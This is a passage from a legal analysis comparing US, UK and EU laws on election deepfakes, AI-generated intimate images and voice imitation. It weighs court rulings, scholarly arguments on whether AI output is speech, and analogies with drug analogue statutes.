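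It also has the clearest record of politicians using such a rule against their critics. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former legislator, sent out mailers with altered photographs of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, to criticise bills the candidates had supported. Another mailer showed a candidate dispensing ten-dollar bills from a petrol pump. Three candidates filed complaints, and the state's election regulator began to investigate.

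The regulator changed his mind the day before the August 2026 court hearing and treated the mailers as satire, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. The judge still granted a preliminary injunction on 16 September, but only for the committee and Bartel. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* summarises her reasoning, which closely follows the California ruling. She reasoned that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored to the compelling interest of protecting elections.

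No court seems to have upheld a narrower election deepfake law on its merits. Mendez suggested that such a law could punish false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. It could also let only candidates harmed by a fake sue.

These laws would cover some of the worst cases. If a cloned voice gives the wrong date for an election, anyone can check that the date is false without guessing how voters will interpret the message. The New Hampshire robocalls are harder to classify because they urged people to stay at home, but a ban on interference with voting might cover them. A realistic fake recording of a candidate confessing to a crime, probably the kind that candidates fear most, would remain a matter for defamation law.

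### Whether AI output is speech at all

States could regulate election deepfakes more easily if the First Amendment did not fully protect what a machine produces. Salib argues that it does not in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a 2024 article in the *Washington University Law Review*. He reasons that when a system like ChatGPT produces text, images or sound, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating anything. The AI has no such rights, and its developer did not set out to express any particular message and cannot predict what the system will produce. The user asked for something new, so the output is no more the user's speech than a friend's answer to a question would be. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the company has no claim either.

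Salib still sees limits on how governments may regulate AI output. Courts could treat it like the speech of foreigners abroad, which is unprotected but which people have an interest in hearing. Regulation would then need only a legitimate and genuine reason. Courts could instead treat AI output as a tool for making speech and apply intermediate scrutiny, a less severe test than the one AB 2839 failed.

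Other scholars disagree with him. Cass Sunstein, for example, regards AI output as the user's protected speech. Courts have barely begun to address the question. In a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death after months of conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026.

Salib's main concern is AI that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and his argument suits a chatbot's answers better than election videos. Kohls used a synthetic voice in his own video about Harris, which he published to make his own point, so the voice was at most a tool for his speech. The theory would not have saved all of AB 2839 either, because the law also covered videos that people edit by hand.

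Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, objects on practical grounds that if the Constitution protects human expression but not machine output, someone has to determine where content came from to know whether it is protected. A court can examine prompts and drafts in a single lawsuit, but a platform with millions of posts usually has only the posts.

Her example is a state that requires a label on machine-made election advocacy but not on identical advocacy by a person. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and publishing posts that the volunteer has never seen. Software that detects AI text might flag these posts. However, OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and such tools wrongly flag people who write in a second language more often than native speakers.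 A signed file record might show that AI was involved, but neither method can show whether a person endorsed the words.

The law would then need a default for posts of unknown origin. If it put the burden of proof on the defendant, as the PROTECT Act does, people would have to prove that they wrote their own posts. Branum expects platforms to check instead whether the account belongs to a real person, which is easier, by using identity documents or body scans. That would take away people's anonymity, which the Supreme Court has protected for political leaflets, and would still not show who wrote a post. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 images of identity documents that users had submitted to prove their age.

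Her objection has less force against rules for a known source, such as a law requiring a company's chatbot to identify itself, because they do not depend on who wrote an anonymous post. For everything else, she proposes that courts ask whether a law burdens the rights of the person who posted the material, the people who want to see it or the developer. Under that approach, a law restricting a satirical video that someone chose to publish during a campaign would again face strict scrutiny.

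## The same examples under each definition

The laws on fake nudes do not depend on how voters will react, but they differ in which pictures they cover. Applying each law to the same seven pictures shows the differences.

Suppose someone has posted each picture online without the consent of the woman it portrays. Everyone in the pictures is plainly an adult, and the prosecution can prove the remaining elements, such as harm. The composite's maker used an editing program with no AI, and the lookalike posed for an ordinary camera.

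The American column applies the definition of a digital forgery in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The British column covers two offences in England and Wales, creating an image under the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) and sharing one under the UK Parliament's *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003). According to SWGfL, a British online safety charity, Scotland and Northern Ireland do not yet have a similar offence of creating such images. The third column shows whether the EU ban covers an AI system that makes pictures of this kind. The last column shows whether the system's provider must add a machine-readable mark, based on the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

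| Picture | US digital forgery | UK offences | EU ban | EU marking duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI nude of a named adult | Yes: "indistinguishable" | Yes: "appears to be" a photograph of her | Yes: "realistic", "identifiable" | Yes: "synthetic" |
| The same image, labelled as AI-made | Disputed: "viewed as a whole" | Yes: "appears to be" | Yes: "realistic" | Yes: a visible label is not "machine-readable" |
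| Recognisable cartoon of her | No: "indistinguishable" | No: "photograph or film" | No: "cartoonish" | Yes, if AI drew it: "synthetic" |
| Realistic composite made by hand | Yes: "technological means" | Yes: "appears to be, or to include" a photograph | No: "AI system" | No: "AI system" |
| Photograph of a consenting lookalike | Disputed: "appears in whole or in part" | Probably: "appears to show" her | No: "AI system" | No: "AI system" |
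| Realistic AI nude of nobody in particular | No: "identifiable individual" | No: "another person" | No: "identifiable" | Yes: "synthetic" |
| Authentic private photo brightened by AI | Disputed, but the offence on authentic images applies | Creating: no, it reveals nothing "not shown in the photograph". Sharing: yes, it "shows" her | No: "does not increase the exposure" | No: "standard editing" |

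### The disputed results

The argument about labels has some support in legislative history. In July 2024 the Congressional Record (2024) printed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims sue over sexual deepfakes. The bill defined a digital forgery with the same sentence that Congress later used in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its next paragraph added that a label on the picture, or the setting in which someone disclosed it, made no difference to whether it qualified. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such paragraph, so a defendant could argue that Congress knew how to make labels irrelevant and chose not to.

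That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators may have thought the extra paragraph only spelled out what the sentence already meant. The prosecution's position is stronger when the label is a caption under the picture than when it is stamped across the body, because a caption is arguably not part of the "visual depiction".

The Senate passed a later version, the U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), in January 2026. It keeps the paragraph on labels, and its findings state that labels do not mitigate the harm. Under it, a woman could recover $150,000 over a labelled fake for which prosecutors might be unable to bring charges. Mohlin would remove this problem from the criminal law too, by forbidding disclaimer defences and dropping the realism requirement.

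Under British law, the creation offence applies even if only the maker ever sees the picture. The maker always knows that it is fake, so "appears to be" cannot mean that it deceives someone. The European Commission similarly tells authorities that its labels should not influence their decision about whether a picture is illegal under other laws.

The lookalike is the hardest case for the American definition, which requires that the woman being imitated "appears" in the picture. She did not pose for the photograph, but she did not pose for the AI nude either, so "appears" probably includes seeming to appear. A judge could also decide that a camera is not the kind of "technological means" the definition requires, since its other examples all involve computing. The offence on authentic images would not help, since the lookalike agreed to the photograph.

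The British creation offence fits the lookalike well because it covers an image that appears to be a photograph of a particular person but is not a photograph of that person, and it does not require software. A photographer who hires a model to impersonate his colleague creates such an image. If the resemblance is loose and only the caption names the colleague, a court would have to decide whether words can make a picture appear to show her. The offence should not cover a performer who happens to look like a famous actress and photographs herself, because she does not intentionally create an image of anyone else.

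Captions also matter for the picture of nobody in particular. If someone generates a nude of an invented woman and posts it under a real woman's name, the American definition may not apply, because it relies on physical features rather than a name to identify her. Under the DEFIANCE Act, "information displayed in connection with" the picture could also identify her, so her name would be enough.

The EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake refers to "existing" people, but the Commission reads that to include people who could plausibly exist. A company that publishes a realistic picture of an invented woman may therefore have to label it as a deepfake, even though the ban on intimate images does not cover it.

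Cartoons are easy to classify unless they combine a drawn body with a photographic face. The American definition still excludes such a picture, because a reasonable viewer would not take the whole picture for an authentic one. The British creation offence may cover it, since the picture appears to "include" a photograph of the woman whose face was used. The EU text can be read either way, because it excludes cartoonish bodies but counts a credible face as realistic.

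EU treatment of the composite depends on which step the AI performed. If AI swapped the face, the Commission's guidelines require a mark, and the ban probably applies too. If a man pasted the face by hand and AI only smoothed the join, the ban does not apply because the AI exposed nothing new, and the mark is probably unnecessary because the guidelines exempt small cosmetic edits.

Read literally, the American definition covers the brightened photograph. Someone used AI to modify an authentic picture, the result is indistinguishable from an authentic picture, and the definition does not require the image to be false. The DEFIANCE Act corrects this by requiring that a forgery "falsely represents" the person or what she is doing. The choice of charge could matter, because the offence on authentic images requires proof that the defendant knew or should have known that the person depicted expected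 privacy, and the forgery offence does not. A court would probably not let prosecutors avoid proving this just because the photograph had been brightened with AI.

If a photograph is too dark to show the body, an AI tool that "brightens" it has to invent what was in the shadow. The exemptions in British and EU law would then no longer apply, because the new picture shows something the old one did not.

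### Imitating a voice

None of these laws covers a person imitating someone else's voice. Even the EU rules apply to sound only if an AI system produced it. In the United States, a different body of law dealt with human imitators long before software could clone a voice.

In the mid-1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing in a television commercial for Ford. When Midler's agent refused, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's recording as she could. People who knew Midler's singing thought it was her. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

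California had a statute against using another person's voice in advertising without consent, but it did not help Midler because the voice on the commercial belonged to Hedwig, who was imitating her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit turned to California's judge-made law and held that an advertiser commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000. The judge-made rule covered the agency's imitation because it depended on resemblance, while the statute, as the court read it, depended on provenance, meaning whose voice was on the tape.

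Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 turns the second approach into a statute. It defines a voice as a sound that listeners can readily identify with a particular individual, "regardless of whether the sound contains the actual voice or a simulation". A simulation need not be made by a machine, so Hedwig's recording would seem to qualify as easily as an AI clone. The Act also goes well beyond *Midler* because it protects people who are not famous, and it covers publishing or performing a voice outside advertising if the publisher knows the person did not authorise it.

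That breadth creates a risk for tribute singers, whose recordings arguably fit the definition. The Act exempts news, comment, satire and parody as far as the First Amendment protects them, which leaves the courts to decide which uses qualify. The definition of a voice does not depend on technology, although the Act also makes people liable for supplying tools whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation.

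English law has no equivalent right. Bosher (2026) explains in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* that celebrities usually have to rely on passing off, a claim that a trader misled customers about the source or endorsement of goods. Rihanna won such a claim against Topshop over a T-shirt with her face on it, because buyers were likely to think she had approved it. ABBA had earlier failed to stop a merchandise seller because the court found no confusion.

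Passing off is therefore of little use against an imitation that the audience recognizes as one, such as a television show that put celebrities' faces on other performers. The American indistinguishability standard has the same limit. Bosher proposes a personality right that would last until 70 years after a person's death, with exceptions for freedom of expression.

### Molecules and faces

Congress could ban fentanyl-related substances by listing five changes to the fentanyl molecule because a laboratory can establish a molecule's structure, and the answer does not depend on who is looking. Nobody could write a similar list for a face. Software can score how alike two faces are, and a legislature could set a threshold, but the score would not settle whether a woman's colleagues recognise her in a generated image, and their reaction is what hurts her.

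The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies a single reasonable-person standard, while the European Commission tells companies to consider the people likely to see a picture or video, including children and older people who may be easier to mislead. Under the Commission's approach, the same video can be a deepfake for one audience but not for another.

This weakens the case for copying the fentanyl rule. A seller who knows his molecule can tell in advance whether a class definition covers it, but a definition based on likeness is not that predictable in close cases.

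The Analogue Act's troubles are a poor guide to how resemblance tests will work for images, because legislators care about a drug's effect and similar structure is a proxy for it. Chemists disagreed about XLR-11 partly because they had no agreed way to compare structures. A fake nude, by contrast, harms the woman because people recognise her. Jurors can look at the picture and decide whether they recognise her, as the original viewers did, and an expert is not obviously better at this. The maker is also unlikely to be surprised by the verdict, since he was trying to make the picture look like her.

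### What a substitute can leave out

When the class ban on fentanyl-related substances made one structure illegal, chemists could turn to nitazenes, which have a different structure and a similar effect. But a fake of a particular woman has to keep her likeness, because it does not humiliate her if nobody recognises her. The history of drug bans therefore makes laws that depend on likeness look easier to evade than they are.

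The statutes require more than likeness, so a maker can avoid them by changing features that the harm doesn't depend on. Editing by hand instead of using a generator avoids both EU rules. Mohlin describes explicit videos on Reddit in which someone had manually replaced the performers' faces with those of celebrities. Adding a label may avoid liability for the American crime, and using a drawing style avoids everything in the table except the marking duty.

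Makers can also change how much of the body is visible. Under the British definition, a picture still counts if digital alteration hides an area no larger than underwear would, so adding a small black bar does not exempt it (UK Parliament's *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003)). Bosher points out that the definition does not cover a fake that removes a woman's headscarf, which can be degrading for someone who chooses to wear one.

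A man can also degrade a woman with a photograph in which she is fully dressed. Parliament has created a further offence of sharing semen-defaced images, though it did not take effect when the legislation passed. Legislators who add such images to the law one kind at a time are working as the DEA did before 2018, when it banned fentanyl analogues individually, though there are probably far fewer kinds of image than analogues.

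Drug law has mostly targeted suppliers, and laws on fakes have started to do the same. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or supply a "thing" for use in generating purported intimate images. The offence took effect on 29 June 2026, five months before the EU ban. A "thing" can be a program or a service, with or without AI, so someone who sells hand-made fakes to order may be committing the offence.

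The Act covers a tool only if a reasonable person would consider that the supplier offered it for this use, so it does not cover ordinary editing programs merely because someone could misuse them. A supplier also has a defence if he took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. This approach resembles drug law more than a ban on individual pictures does, because police can find the customers and advertising of a company selling a nudify app, much as they could with head shops.

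### What the defendant knew

Part of the law on a defendant's knowledge carries over from drugs to images. The maker of a fake nude almost always has the kind of knowledge that prosecutors must prove after *McFadden*, because he knows whose face he used and that the scene never happened. A drug seller may not know the chemistry of what he sells. Requiring knowledge therefore gives the maker of a fake fairer warning than it gives a drug seller, which makes a vagueness challenge easier to answer.

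Separate offences for real and fake images work less well for people who pass pictures on. A courier who believes he is carrying heroin is still guilty if the bag contains cocaine, because he knew he had a controlled drug. But a man who reposts a fake intimate image, believing it is a leaked photograph, may not be guilty of either American offence. Congress could fix this by borrowing the drug rule, so that it would be enough for him to know he was posting an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether it was real or fake.

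Drug law does not help with the question of consent, because a buyer's agreement does not make a sale lawful. British prosecutors must prove that the defendant did not reasonably believe that the woman consented. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires that she did not consent to publication of the forgery, but it does not specify what the defendant must have known about her lack of consent. A court could apply "knowingly" to her lack of consent or only to the act of publishing. The DEFIANCE Act is clearer because it requires that the defendant knew she did not consent or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

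### Speech

The most important difference in American courts is that drugs have no protection like the one the First Amendment gives speech. The Analogue Act has survived nearly every vagueness challenge, but judges apply the vagueness doctrine more strictly to laws on speech, so the Act's record is weak evidence that a vague law on images would survive.

The difference also weakens the case for broad class bans. Congress accepted that its ban on fentanyl-related substances would cover some harmless compounds because it wanted to remove the incentive to invent new variants. A law that banned a substantial amount of harmless speech for the same reason would be open to an overbreadth challenge, and the Supreme Court struck down provisions on that ground in *Ashcroft*. Such a law could also cover satire, which may need to look real and still deserve protection, a problem that drug law doesn't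 have.

American legislators therefore face a tradeoff that drug legislators do not, since the limits that makers can exploit, such as the indistinguishability standard, often also help a law survive in court. This conflict is milder for intimate images than for election videos, because the exception for matters of public concern already protects much satire.

The lessons of drug law apply more directly in Britain, where no such challenge is possible, and to some extent in the EU. EU law protects freedom of expression, and the EU defends its ban as closely tailored and limited to realistic depictions of identifiable people. But EU courts have no separate overbreadth doctrine that lets a defendant escape because the law might punish someone else.

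The EU also adjusts the label for satire. Under the Commission's guidelines, an evidently satirical deepfake needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the work, which avoids the oversized disclaimer that Judge Mendez thought would ruin the joke. The lighter rule applies only if the satire is evident to the people who see it. Christopher Kohls's video of Kamala Harris might not qualify, because some viewers took it for real. A professional satirist who published something similar in Europe could therefore still have to use the ordinary label.
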